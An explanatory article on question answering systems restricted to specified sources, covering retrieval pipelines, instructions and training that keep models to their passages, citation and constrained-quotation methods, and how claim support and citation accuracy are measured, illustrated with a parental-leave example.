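# Reliability of question answering systems restricted to specified sources

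## What does it mean to restrict a system to specified sources?

A restricted question answering system, or restricted system, is a computer program that takes a question in ordinary language and writes an answer using only a chosen set of documents, called its source set. A source set may be a medical reference work, the guidance on a government website, a company's personnel policies or lecture notes uploaded by a student. Current restricted systems run on large language models, the technology behind general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

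A general chatbot will answer questions on almost any subject, and the reader often cannot find out where the answer came from. A system restricted to specified sources is meant to give only what its documents contain, so that the reader can look it up. In practice, the restriction only partly solves the problem. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the help page for the British government's chatbot, states that the tool "only uses GOV.UK guidance to answer questions". It also warns that AI tools can hallucinate, which it explains as confidently providing false information, and advises users to double-check the answers. Researchers often count unsupported statements as hallucinations too, even if they are true. Both notices belong on the page because of how a language model produces text.

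### Language models, and what retrieval adds

A language model calculates which token, a word or fragment of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very long list of numbers that developers set during training by running the model on huge quantities of existing text and adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions.

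Trained-in knowledge is what a model can state without a document, using information its parameters retain from training. For example, a model that has processed thousands of pages about France can correctly complete a sentence about the country. Nobody can tell from the parameters which page a fact came from, and the knowledge includes nothing from after training ended. *SoK*, a survey of retrieval systems (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), links this fixed knowledge to a tendency to hallucinate when a question concerns something new or obscure. A private firm's leave policy is an example of an obscure subject.

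Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model documents before it writes. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) set out the basic design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A component called the retriever turned each chunk and the incoming question into lists of numbers representing their content, then selected the chunks whose numbers best matched the question's, typically five or ten of them. A language model then received the question and the retrieved text and wrote the answer. The short pieces of text that a retriever selects are called passages. Newer systems can search several times, with the model choosing each new query based on the previous results, but they still write from retrieved passages.

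A little notation shows what this does and does not change. For each token of the answer, the model in Lewis and colleagues' design computes

p_θ(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

which is the probability of the next token yᵢ, given the question x, a passage z and the tokens already written. The θ stands for the model's parameters. Take away z and the formula describes a chatbot with no documents at all. The passage is one more thing that the probabilities depend on, and the parameters, with all the trained-in knowledge in them, are still there.

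Lewis and colleagues' experiments show the influence of both the supplied documents and the model's parameters. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one, switching between Wikipedia copies from the two dates without retraining the system. With the copy that matched the date, it correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders, but with the wrong copy the figures fell to 12% and 4%. On a standard set of questions, when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. Some of those answers may rest on indirect clues in the passages, and others presumably came from the parameters.

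This mixing of retrieved text with what the model learned in training can happen within a single phrase. When the system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, one passage strongly influenced the start of the title "The Sun Also Rises", but its influence faded after the first token. The same kind of model with no retrieval, given only "The Sun", completed the title. Lewis and colleagues welcomed this because they wanted correct answers from any source, but in a restricted system it violates the restriction even when the answer is right.

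These were small models by today's standards, and designers now add instructions and checks to hold a model to its passages. For example, Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, the October 2025 official record of the government's chatbot, describes a system that uses only GOV.UK content and "specifically requests" that the language model ignore its training data. Such a request changes the model's input and leaves its parameters intact.

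### Who uses restricted systems, and why

Professional databases were an obvious place to start because their publishers already owned large, edited source sets. UpToDate, a medical reference that clinicians have used for some 30 years, now has an edition called UpToDate Expert AI. Its publisher, Wolters Kluwer, states in *Fast, trusted clinical AI answers* that the answers draw exclusively on UpToDate's own content. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market*, more than 3 million clinicians use UpToDate, and executives said the closed source set distinguishes the new edition from general chatbots. Legal publishers sell comparable tools for case law and statutes.

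With an assistant for uploaded files, the user chooses the sources. The best-known product is Google's NotebookLM, renamed Gemini Notebook in July 2026. *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (Woodward, 2026) reported that it had more than 30 million users by then. Google's help page *Use chat in Gemini Notebook* states that chat responses "only use data from your sources", but it also describes newer, experimental functions that can search the web and can run without any sources. Whether Gemini Notebook counts as a restricted system therefore depends on which functions a person is using.

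Public bodies and companies run restricted systems as help desks. The British government made GOV.UK Chat available to users of its app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and launched it officially on 14 May. Between those dates, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Singapore has a similar trial service that summarises official websites. It is meant for people who do not know which agency to approach, according to SupportGoWhere's *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)*.

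Companies can build their own help desk with a kit such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, where the restriction depends partly on settings. One setting controls the use of "general knowledge", Microsoft's term for what the model learned in training. In its documentation, Microsoft advises companies to turn this setting off if they want answers only from their own sources. But one customer who did so found that the assistant still seemed to mix learned knowledge into its answers, and Microsoft acknowledged in a support note that the setting "may not be functioning as intended". This single complaint doesn't show how common the problem is.

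AI search of the open web works in much the same way as a restricted system, but differs in who picks the documents. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the report of a research seminar held in September 2025, Hagen, Mothe and colleagues describe how search engines have moved from a list of "ten blue links" to a written text with references. Three-quarters of online adults read AI-generated search summaries at least sometimes, according to figures from the British regulator Ofcom quoted by the Government Digital Service. Copilot Studio offers both open and restricted search. A company can limit the assistant to websites it lists, or switch on a web search that covers every public site in Microsoft's Bing index. Somebody has vetted the pages in the restricted version, or at least could have, while nobody has vetted those in the open version.

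Vetting can exclude most of the available material. GOV.UK had over 700,000 pages in October 2025, and the Government Digital Service estimated that about 100,000 remained in the chatbot's source set after filtering. The filtering was mainly intended to remove types of document likely to contain personal data, but also to remove content unsuitable for a chatbot.

Organisations accept this work for practical reasons. A restricted system can draw on current information. Whenever a department publishes or updates a page, GOV.UK's publishing software sends the new text to the chatbot's search index, whereas a model's trained-in knowledge stays as it was. A restricted system can also use documents that no public model has seen, such as personnel files and internal procedures, while respecting existing permissions. In Copilot Studio, when sources require a login, an employee's question retrieves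 only content that the employee may open. Users can also begin to check an answer against its sources, because GOV.UK Chat lists the pages behind each reply and Gemini Notebook attaches quotations that open at the right place in the user's file.

### Four replies to one question

An example shows what such a check can establish. A company's help desk assistant might have two documents on parental leave in its source set. The 2025 staff handbook, which is the current policy, gives 16 weeks, while an old memo that nobody removed gives 12. Neither document states whether the leave is fully paid. If an employee asks "How much leave do I get?", the assistant might give any of four replies.

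| Reply | Is it supported? | Is it true? | Should the system have answered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "16 weeks", citing the handbook | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "12 weeks", citing the memo | Yes, by the memo | No | Yes, but from the handbook |
| "16 weeks on full pay", citing the handbook | The 16 weeks, yes; the full pay, no | The 16 weeks, yes; the full pay, unknown | Yes, but without the claim about pay |
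| "The sources do not say" | No, the handbook gives the figure | No | Yes |

Support is a relation between a statement and a text. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) provides a test for it. When a system makes a statement s and points to some part P of its documents, s is attributable to P if an ordinary hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, to the sentence "According to P, s". Most people would accept both "According to the handbook, you get 16 weeks" and "According to the memo, you get 12 weeks". They would reject "According to the handbook, you get 16 weeks on full pay", because nothing in the handbook corresponds to "on full pay".

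An answer does not have to match the wording of its source. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month his first solo album came out, which is enough to support the statement that he was 25 at the time. By the same reasoning, "nearly four months" would be a supported answer about the leave. The test does depend on which passage the system cites. The answer "16 weeks" fails if it links to the memo, even though the right document is in the source set. The test also depends on the date, since Rashkin and colleagues interpret each statement relative to a time. If the memo had an expiry date that had passed, a careful hearer would no longer agree that, according to the memo, an employee gets 12 weeks today.

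Rashkin and colleagues deliberately assume that the source is a fit reference and leave its quality to other measures. This is sensible for evaluating language models, but a system could pass their test on every statement and still mislead its users. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) notes that a wrong answer can result from a hallucination or from a correct attribution to a document that contains false information. The 12-week reply is an example of the second. An employee who distrusts it and clicks on the citation will find "12 weeks" in the memo and be reassured. The fault lies with whoever left the memo in the source set, or with a retriever that ranked it above the handbook.

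The claim about full pay poses the opposite problem. The company may in fact pay all 16 weeks in full, but the claim would still be unsupported, because nobody could learn this from the two documents. A model could easily produce such a claim from what it learned in training about other employers' policies. The citation makes the lack of support harder to notice, since a reader who opens the handbook will find the 16 weeks and may well stop there.

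People who run these systems make a similar but not identical distinction. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) lists six criteria for a good answer, including groundedness, meaning that a response strictly follows the content the system retrieved, and factual accuracy, meaning that all its facts have been verified against GOV.UK sources. In the leave example, the 12-week reply would meet the first criterion if the system had retrieved only the memo. It should fail the second, provided that the person checking also looks at the handbook. But a reply that repeated a misprint in the handbook would meet both criteria, because accuracy is also judged against the source set. Finding that kind of error takes someone who knows the policy from elsewhere.

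Whether the system should have answered depends on what its sources contain. "The sources do not say" is a refusal, a reply in which the system declines to answer, usually because it finds nothing suitable in its documents. Here the refusal is a mistake, though it looks cautious, because the handbook contains the figure the employee needed. The same reply would have been the best one available if the employee had asked "Is my leave fully paid?", which the handbook does not answer.

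Many questions fall between these cases because the documents answer only part of them. The Government Digital Service would rather a system give a partial answer and acknowledge the gap, or give no answer, than give a misleading one. If an employee asked about both length and pay, the system would answer 16 weeks, link to the handbook, and state plainly that the documents do not specify the pay.

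## How is a system made to answer only from its sources?

When an employee asks "How much leave do I get?", other programs search the company's documents and choose a few pages of text for the language model to work from before it starts writing. These programs provide much of the restriction. The rest depends on how closely the operator, the organisation that runs the system, can keep the model to the text it receives.

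### From the question to the answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the handbook, the memo and every other document into passages. In Azure OpenAI On Your Data, a kit that Microsoft is retiring but whose documentation describes the usual steps in detail, a passage holds at most 1,024 tokens by default, or about 750 English words. Splitting matters because the search will represent each piece of text by a single list of numbers. If a document covers many topics, a single list for all of it reflects the main themes and obscures specific facts, according to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026). For example, if only one page of an eighty-page handbook covered parental leave, that page would hardly affect the handbook's list.

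The best passage size depends on the documents. Microsoft suggests trying 256 or 512 tokens if an assistant keeps replying "I don't know" to questions that the documents answer, and 1,536 if its replies get some details right and miss others. Splitting a document in the wrong place can also change its meaning. If the handbook gives 16 weeks in one paragraph and limits them to staff with a year's service in the next, a split between the two may mean the model receives the 16 weeks without the condition.

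Comparisons of splitting methods have not identified a single best one. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents* (Taiwo and Yusoff, 2026) tested four methods on a company's technical files. Splitting along the documents' own structure gave the best retrieval overall and used less computing than splitting where the topic shifts, but none of the four worked well on piping diagrams. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani, 2026) used a standard set of general-knowledge questions and found that splitting at the ends of sentences gave the best results for the resources used. Letting neighbouring passages overlap, a common precaution against bad cuts, brought no measurable benefit.

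An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar vectors, so "time off after a birth" ends up close to "parental leave" even though the phrases share no words. When the employee's question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector q, and the search compares q with the vector p of each passage. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

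cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

Here ‖q‖ is the length of the vector q, √(q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²). The result is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In a small invented example, each vector has three numbers and the question is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5.

| Passage | Vector | Calculation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old memo on leave | (4, 3, 0) | 24 / (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
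| Handbook page on leave and sick pay | (2, 2, 1) | 14 / (5 × 3) | 0.93 |
| Expenses policy | (0, 3, 4) | 12 / (5 × 5) | 0.48 |

The outdated memo ranks first because it covers only leave, while the handbook page also covers sick pay. Cosine similarity does not account for which document is in force.

Many systems also run a keyword search, which is better at finding exact terms such as form numbers. The standard method, BM25, gives a passage a high score if it contains the question's words, especially the rare ones. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with vector search on 500 questions about a fictional company. With 1,144 documents in the collection, answers based on BM25 scored 74.7 out of 100 and answers based on vector search scored 58.1. With all 511,959 documents, the scores fell to 50.5 and 29.9. The embedding model in this test was small, so a larger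 one might narrow the gap with BM25. The decline in both scores should concern operators, because the relevant documents were in the collection throughout and only irrelevant ones were added.

A filter can keep the memo out of the search results. If every passage is labelled with details such as its date or country, the search can skip anything from before 2025, or anything written for the French office. A legal database can filter out other jurisdictions in the same way. Microsoft's kit accepts such filters. A passage that fails the filter never reaches the model. But filtering depends on accurate labels, and a memo that somebody re-saved last month may carry last month's date.

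A reranker then scores the remaining candidates again. The embedding model processed the question and the passages separately, but a reranker processes the question together with one passage and rates how well they fit. This is more accurate but much slower, since every pair needs its own calculation. *Derivation Prompting* (2026) describes a project that had fewer than a hundred passages, so it could rerank them all, and this consistently gave better results than using vectors. Larger systems rerank a shortlist. Microsoft's cost example for its newer search service has up to 50 passages per query.

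The program now assembles the prompt, the complete text that the language model receives, from the operator's instructions, the selected passages (five by default in the older Microsoft kit), the earlier turns of the conversation and the question. In Microsoft's tests, questions averaged only 10 tokens, while full prompts averaged between 3,997 and 4,854, depending on the model. If the filter has removed the memo, the prompt for the leave question contains the handbook page, and the model will most probably write "16 weeks".

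### The operator controls the passages but not the weights

This pipeline makes the model likely to answer only from its sources, but cannot guarantee it. The model still chooses each token of its answer using the probability p_θ(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁). An operator controls what goes into the passages z and writes part of x, which contains both instructions and the question. But every calculation also uses the trained weights θ. The operator cannot simply remove what the weights encode about other employers' leave policies, because the model uses the same weights to process English.

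Most restrictions therefore make unsupported statements less probable but do not rule them out. Suppose a model adds "on full pay" to 20% of its answers, and a new instruction cuts this to 1%. A help desk that answers the question 10,000 times will still give the unsupported claim to about 100 people. A guarantee requires a rule outside the model that keeps a text out of the prompt or sets a token's probability to zero.

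Limiting the search is a rule of this kind. If the search program has access only to the company's documents, web pages and competitors' handbooks cannot get into z. This guarantees that the passages come from the company's documents, but the answer may still come from elsewhere because the limit has no effect on θ.

Even the guarantee about passages depends on the configuration. Microsoft now offers knowledge bases that can search internal files, but an operator can also connect them to the web through Bing. Other designs only rank the sources by preference. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first drafts an answer from trained-in knowledge. If an automatic check rates the draft above a confidence threshold, the system returns it without opening a document. Otherwise it searches trusted archives,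 then the open web, and apologises if neither supplies enough evidence. On one set of questions about dates and careers, its answers won 83.7% of comparisons with the model's unaided answers, so the design may suit a general assistant. But it does not restrict the system to its sources, because a draft answer to the leave question that was rated highly enough would be returned without consulting the handbook.

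### Telling and training a model to follow its passages

The simplest restriction is to instruct the model to use only the passages, but this does not guarantee that it will. Microsoft's kit has a setting called "Limit responses to your data", which is on by default. According to the documentation, it "encourages" the model to use only that data. Microsoft describes the operator's own written instructions as "only guidance", which the model might not follow in every case, and recommends repeating the instruction for critical behaviour.

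Instructions nevertheless have a strong effect on recent models. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, and then asked a question it answered. Without any instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When told to rely only on the document, all five models did so in nearly every case. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed the document in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Since some models disregarded this second instruction most of the time, the first is a weak basis for guaranteeing that a system will answer only from its sources.

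Earlier answers in a conversation can also affect whether a model follows its source. In another part of the experiment, the models answered from trained-in knowledge before they were shown the contradicting sentence. In this setup, Claude accepted the sentence in 85.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 84.0%. Models were less likely to abandon well-known facts than obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick followed the document for 84.6% of the questions on the least popular subjects and 53.8% of those on the most popular. A large country's statutory minimum leave is better known than a company's private leave policy, so an assistant that has already mentioned the statutory figure may be slower to adopt the one in the company's handbook. This may be one reason to follow Microsoft's advice to clear the chat history before asking an unrelated question.

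All these tests gave the model a sentence that answered the question. An employee's question about full pay is harder because the handbook doesn't answer it. The instruction has to keep the model from using what it learned in training, with no other answer to offer instead. The system should then decline to answer, which it has to learn or decide separately.

Training changes the model's parameters, θ. A developer can further train a finished model on examples in which the passage contradicts what the model has learned and the correct answer is the one in the passage. For instance, the passage might place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the training would reward the answer "Rome". *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses such counterfactual examples to make a model rely more on its passages. It also reports that operators who train a model on their own question-and-answer pairs strengthen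 its tendency to answer from memory if it has already learned most of the answers. The model may then stop using the passages.

Not all developers want a model to always follow its sources. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) trains a model to use helpful passages but keep its own answer when a passage is misleading. This is sensible for a general assistant that reads unvetted web pages, but in a restricted system it could lead the model to override a handbook whose policy is unusual. An operator who rents a model from a large developer gets that developer's chosen balance between following sources and relying on the model's own knowledge. Training toward either behavior makes it more likely but does not guarantee it.

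### Requiring a citation

An operator can also require a source for every statement. The simplest method is to ask for citations in the prompt, but the model generates them token by token, like the rest of its answer, so it can cite a page that does not exist. A safer method uses an ordinary program to retrieve the cited text. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a Claude feature, describes a program that splits the documents into sentences before Claude receives them. Claude marks its claims with references in a fixed format, and the program looks up each reference and copies the text it points to.

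Anthropic states that these citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents", so the employee who clicks on one will find a sentence that exists in the source file. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the sentence supports the claim, or whether every claim has a citation. Anthropic recommends that developers who use the feature to extract data check that each value has at least one citation, because the software does not ensure it. A prompt that asks only for structured data may produce few citations or none.

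A little more notation shows why a citation can fit an answer badly. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built GopherCite, a system that writes an answer and then a quotation to back it up. With c for the retrieved documents, the probability of the pair is

P(answer, evidence | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(evidence | answer, question, c)

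The model writes its answer before the quotation. If it has already written "16 weeks on full pay", the second factor only determines which quotation is likely to follow, and the handbook's sentence about 16 weeks is a good candidate. Requiring citations may still discourage some unsupported claims, since training can reward answers that have good quotations available. But GopherCite was not designed to guarantee that the cited text influenced the answer.

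### Allowing only copied text inside quotation marks

For quotations, an operator can get a real guarantee by interfering with the choice of tokens. The technique is called constrained decoding. At each step, as *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes it, a separate program checks every token in the vocabulary against a rule and sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero. This is known as masking. The remaining probabilities then have to add up to 1 again. If A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of a token v is

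p′(v) = p(v) / (sum of p(u) over all u in A) if v is in A, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the handbook contains the phrase "16 weeks of parental leave" and the model has opened a quotation and written "16 weeks". It gives the next token "on" a probability of 0.6, "of" 0.3 and the closing quotation mark 0.1. The handbook never has "on" after "16 weeks", so the program masks it. Dividing the two remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.4, raises "of" to 0.75 and the closing mark to 0.25. The model can no longer write "16 weeks on full pay" inside the quotation, however high a probability it gave "on", but its weights still determine the relative odds of the two remaining tokens.

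*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, University of Toulouse and Airbus Protect, September 2026) applies this idea with aircraft maintenance in mind, where a paraphrased procedure may not count as compliance. Its method, CHyD, switches between free writing and exact copying. The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket. Each token after that must either continue an unbroken stretch of text from one of the passages or close the bracket. The model cannot end the answer inside a bracket, and if a passage runs out, the program closes the bracket.

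The tests of CHyD used three small open models and four question sets: two medical, one general, and one of 1,420 questions about aviation and space. CHyD was compared with SEMQA, in which a model also puts quotations in brackets but generates them without a mask. In the main tests, the models were given the correct passage so that search errors could not affect the results. The table gives averages over the four sets.

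| Model | Quotations found word for word in the passage: no mask / CHyD | Quotations identical to the reference answer: no mask / CHyD | Seconds per answer: no mask / CHyD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 84.0% / 100.0% | 20.1% / 21.4% | 1.3 / 2.8 |
| Mistral Nemo | 63.9% / 98.5% | 24.1% / 28.4% | 1.6 / 3.1 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 87.1% / 100.0% | 32.8% / 32.6% | 1.3 / 2.9 |

Without the mask, only 37% of Mistral Nemo's quotations on one of the medical sets were word for word. Some of the altered quotations were plausible. For example, a passage about a rule change for air traffic controllers described a test "open to anyone irrespective of experience", and the unmasked model quoted it as "anyone in the general public". With CHyD, between 98.1% and 100% of quotations were exact in every test, including one that added four distracting passages. The masking guarantees exact quotation once it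 starts, but the model still has to trigger it, and Signé and colleagues trace the remaining failures to this step. The models sometimes produced a single token that combined the bracket with the first letter of the next word. The program did not recognise this token, so the masking never started.

The main drawback of the mask is slower answers. With long medical passages, CHyD took six to seven seconds per answer, compared with 1.6 to 2.5 seconds without the mask. Measures of fluency hardly changed.

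An exact quotation is not necessarily the right one, as the middle columns of the table show. Those columns use a strict measure, which counts a quotation that is one word too long as a miss, but a more lenient measure gives similar results for difficult questions. On a set of multiple-choice medical questions, every quotation from Qwen3 was a perfect copy, but the quoted text contained the right answer for only 54% of the questions. Signé and colleagues acknowledge that the model still selects which text to quote, and that their method offers no guarantee about that selection.

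Forced quotation is also older than their paper suggests. Menick and colleagues constrained GopherCite to exact quotations in 2022. After a short round of training, their model quoted exactly about 75% of the time without the constraint, which made the remaining quotations exact too. Willison, a software developer, describes a simpler method devised by Matt Yeung, called Deterministic Quoting, in which the model does not alter the quotations taken from the source documents. Anthropic's citation feature has the same effect, because a program copies out the cited sentences. This approach avoids the slow masking, but the quotation appears beside the model's sentence rather than within it.

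None of these methods constrains the text outside the quotation marks. A system could reply that the employee gets "16 weeks of parental leave" on full pay, where the quotation is exact but the source doesn't support "on full pay". An exact quotation can also mislead, as when a system quotes "12 weeks" from the old memo. If the handbook grants 16 weeks "to employees with a year's service", a quotation that stops after "16 weeks" would wrongly suggest that a new recruit qualifies.

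GopherCite's failures show the same thing with real data. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan from a page about the drink. Human raters judged the answer both plausible and supported. On questions designed to provoke common misconceptions, raters gave 59.3% of the system's answers this rating, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative. Menick and colleagues point out that the quotation requirement encourages such answers. Hardly any documents state that Red Bull does not give people wings, so the system is unlikely to find a quotation that supports the true answer.

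### Long prompts and repeated searches

The pipeline changed in 2025 and 2026, partly because language models can now accept very long prompts. A system can skip the search and give the model whole documents. *Derivation Prompting* describes trying this with Claude models that accept up to 200,000 tokens. Without a search, there is no risk of the search missing the handbook, but unless someone filters the documents beforehand, the model receives the handbook and the memo together.

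Long prompts cannot fully replace searching. In *UNREAL* (2026), a model given prompts of 128,000 tokens scored 1.0% on a demanding test of finding information in long texts. When the same model first selected the relevant parts and then answered from those alone, it scored 24.8%. Bennani found that quality fell beyond about 2,500 tokens, though with a much smaller model. Many sets of sources would also be too large to fit in a prompt. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, written when Gemini Notebook was still called NotebookLM, a notebook can hold 50 sources of 500,000 words each. When there are many sources, the product retrieves the parts most relevant to the question.

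The other development is agentic retrieval, in which a language model directs the search. For example, Microsoft is replacing its older kit with a service that uses a model to break up questions. It would split "How much leave do I get, and is it fully paid?" into two queries, run them at the same time, rerank each set of results and merge the best. Other systems search in rounds, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets operators limit the number of rounds.

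Repeated searching can make up for a poorly worded first query, but later searches find fewer new documents. *ITER* (2026) analysed 26,482 search histories from one such agent. From the eighth search onwards, an average of only 3.9 out of ten results were new to the agent. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, an agent that browsed the company's files directly scored 77.4 on the smallest collection, against 74.7 for BM25, a difference within the margin of error. The agent used 39 times as many tokens per question. BM25 did better once the collection passed about 10 million tokens, and with all the documents in place it scored 50.5 against the agent's 30.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents work best when they start from a ranked list of results. For a company with one handbook and a few dozen policies, either method should be good enough.

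For the restriction itself, an agent is as confined as its tools. If every search tool it can call covers only the source set, then no outside document can enter the prompt, however many rounds it runs. But the prompt no longer consists only of documents and the operator's text. In the formal description by Mishra and colleagues, an agent has a working memory that collects retrieved passages and also the model's own intermediate conclusions. With z₁ to zₖ for the passages and c₁ to cₘ for these conclusions, the probability of the next token becomes

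p_θ(yᵢ | x, z₁ … zₖ, c₁ … cₘ, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The model writes its notes between searches with the same weights it uses to write the answer, so the notes can contain claims that aren't in the sources. For example, if a model searching an employee handbook notes after the first search that "leave of this kind is normally fully paid", the final answer can use that claim as though it came from the handbook. A quotation rule guarantees that quoted text comes from the sources only if the program accepts text from the retrieved passages and excludes the model's own notes.

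## How is support measured, and how do current models score?

To measure how often a system goes beyond its sources, graders usually split each answer into single claims, compare each claim with the source text and count the claims that the text supports. The choices they make at each step can change a model's score by more than the gap between two competing models.

### Splitting an answer into claims

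*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer asking about the rules for a free trial. The source text has four sentences: only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension; only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity first; the trial lasts 14 days; and eligible users may request one seven-day extension. The system replies in one long sentence, which splits into five claims.

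| Claim in the answer | Label |
|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required | Contradicted |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | Supported |
| Verified new users can get one seven-day extension of the free trial | Supported |
| The trial includes priority email support | Not in the source |

The source supports two of the five claims, or 40%. The last claim counts against the answer just as the contradicted ones do, even if it is true.

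In this method, a language model splits the answer into claims. It must make each claim understandable on its own by replacing pronouns with names, and it must keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may". If the answer is "new recruits may qualify for parental leave" and the splitter writes "new recruits qualify", the grader will check a claim that is not in the answer. The splitter receives only the answer, so the source cannot influence how it words the claims.

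The result also depends on how much of the source the grader compares with each claim at once. The claim about the seven-day extension draws on three of the four sentences. Yu and colleagues first compare each claim with overlapping pairs of sentences. No pair contains all the evidence for this claim, so the first pass finds no support, but a second pass over the whole text corrects the mistake. They keep the first pass because a model that checks a claim against a long text can miss a small contradiction.

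The percentage of supported claims is also easy to inflate. The reply "16 weeks on full pay" makes two claims, and the handbook supports only the first. If the assistant had written "The company offers parental leave, which lasts 16 weeks, on full pay", the handbook would support two of three claims, raising the score from 50% to 67%. The employee still couldn't rely on the claim about full pay.

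### Attribution, citation precision and citation recall

Rashkin and colleagues call their "According to P, s" test *attributable to identified sources*, or AIS. A grader applies it to a whole output, and a single unsupported detail is enough to fail it. The score of a system is then

AIS score = outputs whose entire content is attributable to the identified source / all outputs graded

Two other measures cover the citations themselves. Citation recall is the share of statements that have adequate backing, and citation precision is the share of citations that do their job:

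citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / all statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations given

Citation precision and recall can differ. Suppose an assistant writes "You get 16 weeks", cites the handbook, and adds "The leave is on full pay" without a citation. Precision is 100% because its only citation supports the statement it is attached to, but recall is 50% because one of the two statements has no supporting citation. If the assistant then cites the expenses policy for the second statement, which doesn't support it, recall stays at 50% and precision also falls to 50%.

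To score the original reply, "16 weeks on full pay" with one link to the handbook, the grader also has to decide whether to treat the whole sentence or each claim within it as the statement, and whether a citation that supports only half a sentence counts as supporting it.

| Measure | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims supported | 1 of 2 claims | 50% |
| AIS score for the reply | 0 of 1 reply | 0% |
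| Citation recall, by sentence | 0 of 1 sentence | 0% |
| Citation recall, by claim | 1 of 2 claims | 50% |
| Citation precision, if partial support counts | 1 of 1 citation | 100% |
| Citation precision, if only full support counts | 0 of 1 citation | 0% |

All six scores are correct under their own definitions. A company could truthfully advertise "100% citation precision" based on such replies, even though its customers would be misinformed about their pay.

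### Errors per claim and errors per answer

A rate per claim always looks better than a rate per answer, because a long answer gives the model many chances to go wrong. If each claim has a probability p of being unsupported, and the errors are independent of each other, then an answer with n claims contains at least one unsupported claim with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer of five claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error. For 15 claims the chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or 26%, and for 50 claims it is 64%. A supplier whose system gives 15-claim answers could therefore describe it as 98% reliable or as making an error in about a quarter of its answers.

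Errors are rarely independent in practice. A system that retrieves the wrong policy will probably get several claims wrong in the same answer. If 100 answers of 15 claims each contain 30 unsupported claims, the rate per claim is 2%. The number of answers with an error could be anywhere from 2, if the unsupported claims fill whole answers, to 30, if no answer contains more than one. The formula's 26% is close to the upper end of this range, so it probably overstates how many answers go wrong. Anyone who needs the rate per answer should count the answers that contain errors.

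### How far graders agree

Human judgment is the usual standard for deciding whether a text supports a claim, but two careful people sometimes disagree. Human grading is also slow, so most large tests now use a language model as the grader, which researchers call a judge. Researchers usually check a judge by having people grade a sample of the same claims.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests how well language models back up medical claims with exact quotations, includes such a check. Two people and a judge, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, each labelled the same 70 pairs of a claim and a quotation. This is how the first person's labels compared with the judge's:

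| | Judge: full support | Judge: partial support | Judge: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: full support | 30 | 4 | 0 |
| Person: partial support | 0 | 26 | 2 |
| Person: neither | 0 | 0 | 8 |

They agreed on 64 of the 70 pairs, or 91.4%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, even if both had handed out their labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

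κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The person used the three labels 34, 28 and 8 times, and the judge used them 30, 30 and 10 times. Chance agreement is therefore (34 × 30 + 28 × 30 + 8 × 10) / 70², or 0.396, and κ is (0.914 − 0.396) / (1 − 0.396), or 0.86. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. κ was 0.81 between the second person and the judge and 0.85 between the two people, so the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

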